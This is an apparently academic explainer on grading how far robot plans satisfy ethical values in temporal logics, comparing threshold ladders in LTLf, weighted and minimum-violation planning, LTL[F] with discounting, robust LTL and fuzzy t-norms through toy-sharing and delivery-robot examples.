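A is more unequal when measured by the largest shortfall from the average, because one child has no toys. B is three times as unequal when measured by the sum of shortfalls from the best-off child, because three children are behind. Three of the six comparisons are ties. Temkin thinks several such measures capture something that matters about inequality, so he would not expect just one of them to be correct.

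The planner's true-or-false formula for equal shares avoids this dispute, because all these measures are zero for the same divisions and differ only in the values they give to the others. A designer who replaces the formula with a number has to choose one of the measures, and the choice can change which division the robot prefers.

### Sorting common robot values

Many values that a designer might give a robot come in degrees in more than one sense and also have a yes-or-no part. Honesty and consent are the hardest to classify. A robot usually either told a lie or did not, but a truthful answer can be more or less misleading. A patient either agreed to an examination or did not, but may have understood it well or badly, and it can be unclear whether a poor understanding is enough for valid consent. The table leaves out importance and probability because any value can be more or less important,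 and a breach of any value can be more or less likely.

| Value | Senses in which it comes in degrees | What is usually true or false |
|---|---|---|
| Safety distance | amount (how far inside the limit the robot comes), frequency, duration | whether the robot crossed the limit |
| Privacy | amount (how much it records, and about how many people), frequency, duration; "private" is vague | whether it recorded someone who had refused |
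| Honesty | frequency (number of lies), amount (how much a misleading answer leaves out); "misleading" is vague | whether a particular statement was a lie |
| Consent | amount (how much the person knew); "informed" and "freely given" are vague | whether the person said yes |
| Fairness | amount, with competing measures; "fair" is vague | whether the shares were exactly equal |
| Promptness | duration (minutes late), frequency (number of late deliveries) | whether the blood arrived while it was still usable |

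## Can degrees be expressed without changing the logic?

A designer can express many degrees in LTLf by writing several true-or-false formulas for one value, each less strict than the one before. This works in the 2022 planner without changes, but the designer has to fix the number of degrees in advance, and the number of formulas and facts can grow quickly. Other planners also keep every formula true or false, but they score violations by importance, number or duration.

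### A ladder of thresholds

In the five-toy case, a 3–2 split tied with a 4–1 split because both violate exact equality. Suppose the designer replaces equality with two values about the final state, "the difference is at most 1" and "the difference is at most 3". If the robot hands out all five toys, these formulas separate the possible splits:

| Split | Difference | At most 1 | At most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
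| 3–2 | 1 | true | true |
| 4–1 | 3 | false | true |
| 5–0 | 5 | false | false |

The AtLeast formula that Grandi and colleagues use for equal shares is enough to express both values. The difference is at most 1 if, for every *n* from 1 to 4, Beth has at least *n* toys whenever Adam has at least *n* + 1, and the same holds with the children swapped. The designer writes AtLeast(toys, Adam, *n* + 1) → AtLeast(toys, Beth, *n*) for each *n*, adds the versions with the children swapped, joins them all with "and", and puts FG in front of the whole formula. Changing *n* + 1 to *n* + 3 gives the other value, a difference of at most 3.

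Both of the planner's orders recover the ranking in the table, provided nothing else shares the priority level. In any list of formulas φ₁, …, φₙ where each formula implies the next, a plan that satisfies one formula also satisfies every later one. The set of formulas a plan satisfies is therefore either empty or runs from some φᵢ to φₙ. Given any two such sets, one contains the other, so the inclusion order can always compare the plans. If the sets differ, the containing set has more members, so the counting order agrees.

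The proof depends on each formula implying the next. If the designer wrote "the difference is exactly 1" and "the difference is exactly 3" instead, the 3–2 and 4–1 splits would satisfy one formula each, so they would tie under the counting order and be incomparable under the inclusion order.

This ladder also removes the incentive to level down. Under exact equality, the best outcome was for the robot to give each child two toys and keep the fifth. With "at most 1" as the strictest formula, 2–2 and 3–2 satisfy the same formulas, so the designer can put "the robot holds no toy" one level lower to break the tie in favour of 3–2. When the robot hands out an even number of toys, the difference is also even, so "at most 1" still requires an equal split, such as 3–3 for six toys.

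### Counting blasts of the horn

A ladder for repeated breaches needs a count of them, which the delivery robot's single fact "annoyed" does not provide. The designer can replace "annoyed" with two facts, "annoyed once" and "annoyed twice". Sounding the horn always makes "annoyed once" true, and it makes "annoyed twice" true if "annoyed once" already held. In the action theory of Grandi and colleagues, an action's conditions refer to the state before the action, so the first blast cannot make both facts true.

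| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| horn, move | annoyed once | annoyed once, destination | – |
| horn, horn, move | annoyed once | annoyed once, annoyed twice | annoyed once, annoyed twice, destination |

The values are now G¬(annoyed once) and G¬(annoyed twice). A plan with no horn blasts satisfies both, a plan with one satisfies only the second, and a plan with two satisfies neither. The planner therefore ranks one blast above two, which it could not do before.

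In the 2023 follow-up, formulas can mention actions, so the designer doesn't need a counter. The formula F(horn ∧ XF horn), where "horn" means that the robot is using the horn, is true if the robot uses it at least twice. To count each further use, the designer has to add another nested layer to the formula.

Nested "next" operators can grade promptness in a similar way. For example, destination ∨ X(destination ∨ X destination) is true if the robot arrives within two steps. This measures lateness only if steps correspond to time. In the published example, asking someone to move takes one step, however long the person takes to do it, so the designer would have to model each minute of waiting as a separate action.

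### What a ladder costs

In principle, a ladder can reproduce any ranking of state sequences up to a fixed length. A finite number of facts allows only finitely many such sequences, and an LTLf formula can describe each one state by state, so each formula in the ladder could list every sequence that reaches a given grade. But six facts allow about 8.5 × 10³⁷ different sequences of 21 states, too many to list in practice. The limitation that Grandi and colleagues describe is therefore mainly about how fine the grades are and how compactly a designer can write them.

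Some degrees cannot be expressed this way if histories can be arbitrarily long. A finite set of formulas gives finitely many grades, so it cannot express "the fewer blasts, the better" when the number of blasts has no upper limit. With only the two values above, a third blast makes no difference. LTLf also cannot check whether two counts, such as the numbers of turns two children have had with a toy, are equal if both can grow without limit.

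Even modest ladders can require very long formulas or many states. With 101 toys, the AtLeast formula for "Adam has at least 50" has about 2 × 10²⁹ parts. Using extra facts to count the toys avoids such a long formula, but each new fact doubles the number of possible states. Replacing the delivery robot's single fact "annoyed" with ten facts for counting blasts would increase its possible states from 64 to 32,768.

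A designer can get more grades from fewer formulas by using more priority levels. For example, three facts can store the number of blasts, from 0 to 7, in binary. Three values can then require each digit to be 0 at the end of the plan, with the most significant digit at the highest level. Comparing plans level by level gives the same result as comparing the numbers. Seven formulas are enough for counts up to 127. However, "the third binary digit was 0" is a poor explanation of an ethical choice, and the levels have to be next to each other.

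Measurements need a new atomic fact for every threshold. To grade danger near the operating theatre, the designer could label using the horn "dangerous" within 20 metres and "very dangerous" within five. The designer could then rank avoiding the "very dangerous" use above the robot's goals and avoiding the merely "dangerous" use below them. This would let the robot use its horn for an urgent delivery at 19.9 metres but not at four. There is still an abrupt change, but it is now at five metres, where the designer thinks the danger is serious.

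### Two ladders at one level

Ladders work less well when two of them share a priority level. Suppose the delivery robot has three formulas for annoyance and three for promptness. Each ladder then has four grades, which gives 16 combinations and 120 pairs of combinations. Under the inclusion order, 36 of those pairs are incomparable because one plan is quieter and the other is faster. With nine formulas in each ladder, 2,025 of the 4,950 pairs are incomparable. The inclusion order therefore gives no guidance when the robot has to trade one value against the other.

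The counting order can compare any two plans, but it gives every formula equal weight, so one more blast of the horn matters as much as missing one more promptness threshold. If the thresholds are a minute apart, a blast that saves five minutes is clearly worthwhile, since the plan loses one formula and gains up to five. If they are five minutes apart, the same blast gains only one formula and the plans tie. The designer's choice of spacing therefore determines how much time a blast must save to be worthwhile.

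Putting the ladders at separate levels avoids this, but then the slightest improvement on the higher ladder outweighs any improvement on the lower one. A compromise is to alternate between the two ladders, for example by ranking "at most two blasts" first, then "at most ten minutes late", "at most one blast" and "at most five minutes late".

### Ranking and weighting violations

Another approach is to leave the formulas alone and change how the planner compares violations. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail on the runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a person, and going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft. The system compares the gravest concern each plan violates and, if those are equally grave, the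 number of violations, so it turns left. It does not account for how far a plan violates a concern.

Grandi and colleagues credit the later version, described in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), with tracking repeated violations. Its rules link violations to particular actions, so a second blast of the horn could count separately from the first. But in the 2013 definition, the system compares sets of violated concerns, and a set contains each concern only once. A designer using that definition would again have to build a ladder, listing the second blast as a separate concern.

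*Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2006) attaches scores to ranked alternatives, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. In one example, Claire gives pizza a score of 0, spaghetti 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. Each alternative is a true-or-false temporal formula, and a plan gets the score of the first one it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none. For the toys, a designer could give "the difference is at most 1" a score of 0 and "at most 3" a score of 0.3. A 3–2 split would then score 0, a 4–1 split 0.3 and a 5–0 split 1. These scores show that 4–1 is closer to 3–2 than to 5–0, which a ranking without scores cannot show.

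The language can combine several preferences by taking the worst or best score, adding the scores, or comparing them in order of priority. It can compare any two plans. Grandi and colleagues object that the language cannot efficiently represent their value base. One likely reason is that it does not allow sums inside a priority order, so it has no direct way to count the satisfied values at one level before moving to the next.

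Bienvenu and colleagues compared their planner with a simple search that tries shorter plans first, using 60 versions of the dinner problem. Their planner examined no more partial plans than the simple search in 56 cases, and often about a tenth as many. In one case it examined 52, while the simple search examined 432. Their planner ran out of memory in two cases, but solved all 60 after the researchers added a few rules to exclude pointless plans, such as driving twice in a row. The experiment measured search effort and did not test whether the scores match what people want.

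Weighted soft constraints go further by giving every violation a numerical penalty. Grandi and colleagues rejected this approach, citing Juma, Hsu and McIlraith (2012), *Preference-Based Planning via MaxSAT*, as an example. In an earlier workshop version, *Exploiting MaxSAT for Preference-Based Planning*, the planner must satisfy all the hard constraints and then minimise the total weight of the soft constraints it violates. In one example, a preference about delivery time has weight 10 and one about location has weight 5. Each preference concerns only the final state, and each violation counts once. A designer can still grade a value by weighting a ladder of constraints. If violating "at most 1" adds a penalty of 1 and violating "at most 3" adds 5, then the total penalty is 0 for 3–2, 1 for 4–1 and 6 for 5–0.

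Juma and colleagues tested their planner on problems from four domains of the 2006 International Planning Competition. It was consistently faster than an earlier planner of the same type, sometimes by a factor of ten. Planners based on heuristic search were generally even faster and solved more problems, though their plans were of similar quality.

A designer who uses weights can still protect safety by giving it a weight greater than the sum of all the lesser weights. Juma and colleagues use the same method to enforce hard constraints. It works because each constraint can be violated only once, which limits the total penalty. If a planner adds a penalty for every repetition, enough small breaches can outweigh a large one.

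### Paying for every step of a breach

Minimum-violation planning measures how much of a history a planner would have to ignore for a formula to be true. An automaton for the formula reads the history one state at a time, and the planner can skip a state but incurs a penalty for doing so. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) say that several earlier planners use this "weighted skipping", including one by Tumova and others (2013). Those planners use LTL on finite histories and assume that the effects of actions are certain. In their 2026 work on vehicles, Halder and colleagues extend minimum-violation planning to signal temporal logic.

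In the original delivery example, the plan "horn, move" has two annoyed states and "horn, horn, move" has three. With a penalty of 1 per skipped state, their total penalties are 2 and 3. This breaks the tie, but the penalty measures how long "annoyed" stays true, not how often the robot uses the horn. One blast followed by a long journey would receive a higher penalty than two blasts followed by a short one. Skipping states also cannot make the goal "eventually destination" true if the robot never arrives.

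Kasenberg and Scheutz extend the idea to actions with uncertain effects. Each norm in their system is an LTL formula with a weight. At every step the robot either keeps a norm or suspends it, and suspending it adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The system multiplies a penalty at step *t* by 0.99ᵗ, so later violations count for less, and then looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty.

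They tried it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not interrupting someone who is talking 5, avoiding damage to the robot 200, and preventing injury to people 40,000. With only the cleaning norm, the robot could not keep the rooms clean all the time, because the person kept making messes and its battery ran down. It cleaned for as long as it could and suspended the norm while it recharged. The other three scenarios involved conflicts between norms:

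| Situation | Robot's choice | Cost | Rejected option | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps | wait | 2.97 | vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | vacuum it | 200 | leave it for one step | at least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and a person who may be on the phone | warn them and leave the glass | 103.96 | vacuum it | 200 |

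Waiting for the puddle carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, with one term for each step the floor is dirty. Leaving the glass for one step carries a penalty of 1 for the dirt plus 5,000 for a 12.5% chance of injury. The calculation therefore combines how serious a breach is with how likely it is.

In the last scenario, the robot's best action depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, the expected cost of interrupting the call is 3.96, and leaving the floor dirty forever costs 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. At 0.995, the dirty floor would cost 200 and warning the person would cost about 204 in total, so the robot would do better to vacuum the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz use discounting to keep the total cost of an endless violation finite, but they acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

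Discounting also limits how far the penalties for small breaches can add up. Violating all three lesser norms forever would carry a total penalty of 20,600, which is less than the 40,000 for one certain, immediate injury but more than the 20,000 for a 50% chance of one. In principle, the robot could therefore accept an even chance of injuring someone to avoid enough lesser violations, which a strict priority for safety would rule out.

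The method's time and memory use grow exponentially with the number of norms, so it quickly becomes impractical for larger sets. It also measures how long a breach lasts but not how large it is. Breaking the cleaning norm adds a penalty of 1 per step whether there is one small mess or both rooms are filthy, because "rooms clean" is false in either case. To penalize filthier rooms more, the designer would have to add thresholds for dirtiness, each with its own weight.

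## How do temporal logics with numerical truth values work?

In a numerical temporal logic, every part of a formula has a satisfaction degree from 0 to 1. The designer can multiply or average these degrees inside the formula and use the result in the rest of it. Planners that add up penalties, by contrast, do their arithmetic outside the logic, after each formula is found true or false. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2016) uses a numerical temporal logic called LTL[F] to judge how well hardware and software meet a specification, not just whether they do.

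### LTL[F] clause by clause

The F in brackets is a set of functions that the designer chooses, and has nothing to do with the F of "eventually". Each function takes one or more degrees and returns another. On a finite history with last position *k*, the usual operators work as follows at position *t*:

- An atomic fact *p* scores 1 if *p* belongs to state *t*, and 0 otherwise.
- ¬φ scores one minus the degree of φ.
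- φ ∧ ψ scores the smaller of the two degrees, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- Xφ scores whatever φ scores at *t* + 1, or 0 if *t* is the last position.
- For φ U ψ, consider each position *t′* from *t* to *k*. Take the smallest of ψ's degree at *t′* and φ's degrees at every position from *t* up to but not including *t′*. The largest number obtained this way is the degree of φ U ψ.

Suppose φ scores 1, 0.6 and 0.9 at three successive positions, and ψ scores 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Stopping at the first position gives 0.2. Stopping at the second gives 0.5, the smaller of 0.5 and 1. Stopping at the third gives 0.6, because φ dropped to 0.6 at the second position. So φ U ψ scores 0.6, the highest of these values. The same clause implies that Fφ scores the highest degree φ ever reaches, and Gφ the lowest.

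If the designer uses only these operators, every formula scores 0 or 1 and LTL[F] is just LTL. Intermediate degrees come from extra functions called quality operators. One multiplies a degree by a constant, and another, written ⊕, takes a weighted average of two degrees.

### Requests and grants

The paper's first example is a system that receives requests and should grant each one immediately, for two steps in a row. The formula is G(request → (grant ⊕ X grant)), with a weight of 3/4 on "grant" and 1/4 on "X grant". An "if … then" formula scores the larger of one minus the first part and the second part, so a position without a request scores 1. A position with a request scores as follows:

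| Grant at this step | Grant at the next step | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 3/4 |
| no | yes | 1/4 |
| no | no | 0 |

For example, a history of six states might have requests at positions 0 and 3 and grants at positions 0, 1 and 4. The request at position 0 scores 1, and the one at position 3 scores 1/4 because its grant comes a step late. "Always" takes the lowest of these scores, so the whole history scores 1/4. On a finite history, a request in the last state can score at most 3/4, because there is no next state in which the grant could continue.

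A history with no requests scores 1. Almagor and colleagues show how to prevent this by adding a second condition that caps the score at 1/4 when nobody makes a request. This makes sense when testing a scheduler, where the absence of requests suggests a faulty test. It would be a mistake for a value like answering every call for help, because a robot would then score higher if somebody got into trouble.

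### Degrees from true-or-false facts

All of this works even if every atomic fact is either true or false. For example, the three-digit binary counter for horn blasts can be written with the facts "four", "two" and "one". The formula FG(¬four ⊕ (¬two ⊕ ¬one)), with a weight of 4/7 on "¬four" and, inside the inner brackets, 2/3 on "¬two", scores 1 − *n*/7 after *n* blasts. Silence scores 1, one blast 6/7 and seven blasts 0. Because the formula gives a single value, the digits no longer need separate priority levels. Similarly, in the toy example, an equal-weight average of "the difference is at most 1" and "the difference is at most 3" scores 1 for a 3–2 split, 1/2 for 4–1 and 0 for 5–0.

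These formulas still amount to a series of thresholds with numbers attached. Almagor and colleagues prove that a formula with *n* symbols has at most 2ⁿ possible degrees. They also prove that for any LTL[F] formula and any set of degrees, some ordinary LTL formula is true exactly when the degree falls in that set. LTL can therefore already express whether a history scores at least 0.8, though the LTL formula may be exponentially longer. LTL[F] adds compactness and a way to trade one part of a formula against another.

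The 2016 paper defines LTL[F] with atomic facts that are either true or false, and includes graded facts, such as "distressed" to degree 0.6, as an optional extension. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) instead describes LTL[F] as requiring the designer to score every atomic fact between 0 and 1. Graded facts are built into SL[F], a logic for the strategies of several agents that Patricia Bouyer, Orna Kupferman and others introduced in 2019.

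Another quality operator raises the lowest degree that a formula can have. It replaces a degree *x* with λ*x* + (1 − λ), so a smaller λ makes a requirement less necessary. In the paper's example, a drinks machine must always have coffee or tea and should preferably have both. With λ = 3/4 on the preference, the machine scores 1 with both drinks, 1/4 with one and 0 with neither. The delivery robot's requirement could be "never dangerous, and preferably never annoying", with λ = 1/4 on the second part. Asking then scores 1, using the horn far from the theatre scores 3/4, and using it near the theatre scores 0.

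That 3/4 means something different from the 6/7 for a single blast. The robot has violated G¬annoyed completely, and the score is high only because the designer considers annoyance unimportant. The operator therefore mixes a value's importance with how fully the robot satisfies it. It also gives every dangerous plan 0, whether or not the plan annoys anyone, whereas a planner with strict priorities would still prefer the quieter of two dangerous plans.

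### Paying for delay

A formula that grades lateness with nested "next" operators treats all arrivals after its last threshold as equally late. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) removes this limit by adding versions of "until" and "eventually" whose degree falls with every step of waiting. The designer chooses a discounting function η(*i*) that keeps decreasing and approaches 0 as the number of steps *i* grows, such as 0.9ⁱ or 1/(*i* + 1). Discounted "eventually φ" multiplies φ's degree at each step *i* by η(*i*) and takes the largest result. With η(*i*) = 0.9ⁱ, arriving at step 2 scores 0.81 and arriving at step 5 scores 0.59.

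Suppose the person in the corridor takes three steps to move aside after the robot asks. The robot can then use its horn and arrive at step 2, or ask, wait and arrive at step 5. Quietness, G¬annoyed, scores 0 for the horn and 1 for asking. If the designer averages the two values with a weight of *w* on quietness, the plans score:

- horn: 0.81(1 − *w*)
- ask and wait: *w* + 0.59(1 − *w*)

The robot uses its horn if 0.22(1 − *w*) is greater than *w*, which means that *w* is less than about 0.18. So it uses its horn if the designer gives quietness a sixth of the total weight, but not if the designer gives it a fifth.

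The tipping point depends on the discounting function:

| Discounting function | Arrival at step 2 | Arrival at step 5 | Horn wins if quietness weighs less than about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 per step | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 per step | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 per step | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 per step | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 1/(*i* + 1) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Steeper discounting makes the robot readier to use its horn until the discount factor falls to about 0.74. Below that, even the fast plan scores so little that speed matters less again. Speed also matters less on longer trips. If the horn means arriving at step 20 instead of step 23, the same three steps are worth only 0.03, and the robot stays quiet if quietness has a weight of just 0.03. When a surgeon needs blood by a certain time, the minutes around the deadline matter most, so discounting fits poorly and a ladder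 of thresholds fits better.

Discounting "always" makes a late breach lower the score less than an early one. The score is the lowest value of 1 − η(*i*)(1 − *x*), where *x* is the formula's degree after *i* steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot scores 0.1 if it first annoys someone at step 1, 0.41 at step 5, and 0.88 at step 20. The planner could therefore raise the robot's score by postponing the horn, even if waiting helped nobody. Kasenberg and Scheutz's doubt about discounting future wrongs applies here too. A designer can avoid the problem by discounting goals such as arrival but not prohibitions.

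The 2016 paper also allows the degree to approach a number other than 0. In its example, a computer may tidy its disk when it has time. The degree is 1/2 if the computer never does this and higher if it does. A designer could treat an optional kindness in the same way, so that it raises the degree when the robot does it but doesn't count as a failure when the robot doesn't.

### What a computer can still work out

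Researchers usually measure the difficulty of such logics on two problems. Model checking takes a model of a system and finds the lowest degree to which any of its possible histories satisfies a formula. Synthesis constructs a controller that guarantees the highest possible degree whatever inputs arrive. According to Almagor and colleagues, model checking for LTL[F] is in PSPACE, and synthesis is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. Both results match those for ordinary LTL, provided the designer's functions are not too hard to compute. The proofs rely on the finite number of possible degrees, which lets an ordinary automaton track the degree of every part of the formula.

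Discounted formulas can have infinitely many degrees, so this method does not carry over directly. But Almagor and colleagues prove that a computer can always decide whether every history of a system scores at least a given threshold. This works because, after enough steps, later events are discounted too heavily to change the answer. With exponential discounting, such as a factor of 0.9 per step, the problem is PSPACE-complete. As of 2016, it was still not known how to compute the exact lowest degree, although repeated threshold tests can approximate it as closely as needed.

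Threshold questions about a system remain decidable when discounted formulas are multiplied by constants, but not when they are averaged. Even with only one discounting function and an equal-weight average, no algorithm can answer every such question. The average of quietness and prompt arrival is a formula in this logic, which combines discounting with averaging.

The toy example helps explain the proof. If Adam has a toy for *i* steps and Beth then has it for *j* steps, discounted "until" formulas can give their turns the degrees η(*i*) and η(*j*). Averaging η(*i*) with 1 − η(*j*), and η(*j*) with 1 − η(*i*), then taking the smaller result gives exactly 1/2 if the turns were equally long and less otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, turns of three and five steps score 0.43, and three and ten steps score 0.31.

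This measures fairness by degrees for turns of any length, which no set of LTLf formulas could do. But a logic that can test whether two unlimited counts are equal can also describe a simple computer with two counters. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a computer halts, so none can answer every threshold question in the combined logic.

Scoring one given plan is much easier. Almagor and colleagues note that an LTL[F] formula can be scored in polynomial time by working up from its smallest parts. They do not say this about LTL[F] combined with discounting, but the argument extends to it when the history is finite. With exponential discounting, a computer can start at the last state and work backwards. At each position, the degree of a discounted "φ until ψ" is the larger of ψ's degree and a second number, which is the smaller of φ's degree and λ times the "until" formula's degree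 at the next position, where λ is the discount factor per step. An average needs only the degrees of its two parts at the same position. A plan of twenty actions has 21 states, so a formula with ten parts requires 210 small calculations.

Grandi and colleagues' planner could therefore compare two plans by degree about as easily as it compares them now. Undecidability is also no obstacle if plans have a maximum length, because the planner could in principle score them all. The difficulty is the number of plans, as it is with true-or-false values.

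Some researchers have taken the framework closer to planning. The 2016 paper cites work by Nakagawa and Hasuo (2015) that constructs systems with nearly the best possible degree, and a version by Almagor and Kupferman (2015) that maximises the expected degree when the environment behaves randomly. The second combines degree with probability, which is needed in Jackson's case of the three medical treatments. The examples in the papers on LTL[F] and discounting come from engineering (schedulers, servers, a faulty disk and a mechanical arm), and none involves ethical values. The formulas for the hospital robot and the two children are untested illustrations.

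### Only the worst moment counts

Because "always" takes the lowest degree in the history, it registers how bad the worst moment was but not how long it lasted. Suppose people's annoyance wears off, and each state of a ten-state history scores 1 if everyone is calm, 0.5 if someone is annoyed and 0 if someone is very annoyed:

| History | Degree of "always" | Mean of the ten states |
|---|---|---|
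| annoyed in one state | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| annoyed in all ten states | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| very annoyed in one state, calm in the rest | 0 | 0.9 |

The first two histories tie, although the second has ten times as much annoyance. The third ranks last because of a single bad moment. The problem of the second blast of the horn therefore recurs in the numerical logic, because after one state at 0.5, further states at 0.5 do not lower the value. "Eventually" has the opposite fault, since it takes the highest degree, so one good moment is enough for a high value.

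For some values, the worst moment is what matters. If a robot must keep its distance from patients, the right measure may be the closest it ever came. For noise or surveillance, duration matters too, and the designer has to add it to the formula another way. One option is to count the bad steps with extra facts, as with the blasts of the horn. Another is to express the mean with nested averages and "next" operators, but this works only for histories of one fixed length. In a shorter history, "next" scores 0 after the end, so a quick plan would look worse than it was. An operator that averages over any number of steps would be more convenient. Almagor and colleagues report that Bouyer and others added such operators to LTL in 2014 and found that satisfiability and model checking became undecidable.

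### Grades without numbers

LTL[F] and discounting both depend on numbers that the designer supplies. Tabuada and Neider wanted to grade violations without them. Their robust LTL has the same formulas as LTL, apart from dots that mark the temporal operators, but five truth values in place of two. For "always *p*", where *p* is an atomic fact, the truth value depends on four ordinary LTL formulas, from the most to the least demanding:

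- G*p*: *p* always holds.
- FG*p*: from some point on, *p* always holds.
- GF*p*: *p* holds again and again without end.
- F*p*: *p* holds at least once.

Each formula implies the next, so a history can satisfy all four, the last three, the last two, only the last or none, which gives five truth values. The first counts as true and the other four as increasingly serious degrees of falsity. Tabuada and Neider use the minimum for "and" because every other standard candidate sometimes scores a conjunction below both of its parts.

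Robust LTL is mainly meant to improve specifications of the form "if the environment behaves as expected, the system will do its job". In LTL, one lapse by the environment makes the whole specification true, and the system may then do anything. In robust LTL, a small lapse by the environment allows only an equally small lapse by the system. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (Nayak, Neider and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to a logic that can also describe what a robot could do next. In its example, an office robot should always be able to return to its dock in one step, provided people never visit the dock. If people visit a few times and then stop, the robot must still, from some point on, always be able to return in one step.

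These grades require little extra computation. Tabuada and Neider construct an automaton whose size grows like 5ⁿ for a formula with *n* parts, compared with 2ⁿ for the usual LTL construction. Nayak and colleagues confirm that model checking and synthesis stay in the same complexity classes as for LTL.

However, these truth values are coarse. Two breaches of "always *p*" receive the same truth value as two hundred, as long as they eventually stop. "Eventually *p*" has only two truth values when *p* is an atomic fact, so arriving at step 2 receives the same value as arriving at step 500.

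Robust LTL loses a further grade on the finite histories that a robot's plans produce. There, as before, FG*p* means that *p* holds in the last state. GF*p* requires that from every position, including the last, *p* holds then or later. From the last position nothing comes later, so GF*p* is also true exactly when *p* holds in the last state. The two formulas can no longer differ, and no history can satisfy GF*p* without FG*p*:

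| Formulas satisfied | Infinite history | Finite history |
|---|---|---|
| all four | *p* always holds | *p* always holds |
| all but G*p* | *p* fails, but only finitely often | *p* fails at some point but holds at the end |
| GF*p* and F*p* | *p* holds and fails infinitely often | impossible |
| only F*p* | *p* holds, but only finitely often | *p* holds at some point but not at the end |
| none | *p* never holds | *p* never holds |

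The four remaining grades depend heavily on the last state. In the delivery example, annoyance never wears off, so every plan that uses the horn starts with everyone calm and ends with someone annoyed. It gets the second-lowest grade whether the robot uses the horn once or ten times. If annoyance did wear off, a robot that annoyed people in 99 states and left them calm in the hundredth would get a better grade than one that annoyed somebody only in the last state.

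## What does fuzzy logic add, and has it been tried on robot ethics?

The basic form of LTL[F] computes every degree from facts that are either true or false. In fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed in the 1960s, vague words such as "near" and "distressed" can themselves apply to a degree. Fuzzy logic also has several versions of "and", and the choice of version can change how the same plans are ranked. Researchers have recently tried fuzzy logic on the decisions of imaginary care robots. Their systems grade the circumstances of a decision, such as how distressed a patient is, but not how well a whole history satisfies a value.

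### Degrees for vague words

A membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a vague term applies to something. For the delivery robot, "near the theatre" could have degree 1 within 10 metres, degree 0 beyond 30 metres, and decrease linearly in between. The degree is then 0.505 at 19.9 metres and 0.495 at 20.1, so a small error in the robot's position now changes the degree only slightly.

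Designers usually choose among a few standard shapes for a membership function. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses trapezoids to grade a patient's condition, because the flat top gives a whole range of readings full membership. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) grades age with curves that Zadeh proposed, which make a 40-year-old young to degree 0.1 and middle-aged to degree 0.29. These degrees measure how well each word fits a known age. They are not probabilities, and they do not add up to 1.

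### Three versions of "and"

A robot that should share both equally and generously needs a single degree for "equal and generous". Fuzzy logicians calculate it with a t-norm, a function that combines two degrees into one. The order and grouping of the parts must make no difference, raising one part must never lower the result, and combining any degree *x* with 1 must give *x*. The main t-norms are:

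- **Minimum:** the smaller of *x* and *y*.
- **Product:** *x* × *y*.
- **Łukasiewicz** (after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz): *x* + *y* − 1, or 0 if that is negative.

All of them match ordinary "and" when each part is fully true or fully false, but they can give different results when a part is only partly true. In the earlier example of the robot with five toys, we can measure equality by dividing the difference between the children's shares by the number of toys given, then subtracting the result from 1. Generosity is the fraction of the five toys that the robot gives away.

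| Children's toys | Equality | Generosity | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2–2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4–1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 1–1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A 2–1 split in which the robot keeps two toys ranks above a 4–1 split under the minimum, ties with it under the product, and ranks below it under Łukasiewicz. The measurements are the same under all three t-norms, so the designer who picks one is making an ethical choice.

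The minimum scores a division only by whichever value it satisfies less well, so full generosity cannot make up for poor equality. The Łukasiewicz conjunction adds up the shortfalls. It ranks a 4–1 split above 2–1, because 4–1 falls short by 0.6 on equality and by nothing on generosity, while 2–1 falls short by 0.33 and 0.4. The product, in this example, ranks divisions entirely by how many toys the worse-off child gets. If the robot gives away *n* toys and the shares differ by *d*, the product is (1 − *d*/*n*) × *n*/5, which equals (*n* − *d*)/5, and *n* − *d* is twice the smaller share.

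None of these t-norms completely avoids levelling down. Łukasiewicz ranks 1–1 above 2–1, and the minimum ranks 2–1 above 4–1, although in each case the preferred split gives one child fewer toys and the other no more. And 3–2 ties with 2–2 under every t-norm, because combining 0.8 with 1 always gives 0.8. To break that tie, the designer has to treat the two values unequally, for example with a quality operator such as a weighted average.

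The choice of "and" also affects "always", which amounts to joining every state in the history with "and". Suppose each state in which someone is mildly annoyed scores 0.9 for quietness and every other state scores 1:

| Annoyed states | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0 |

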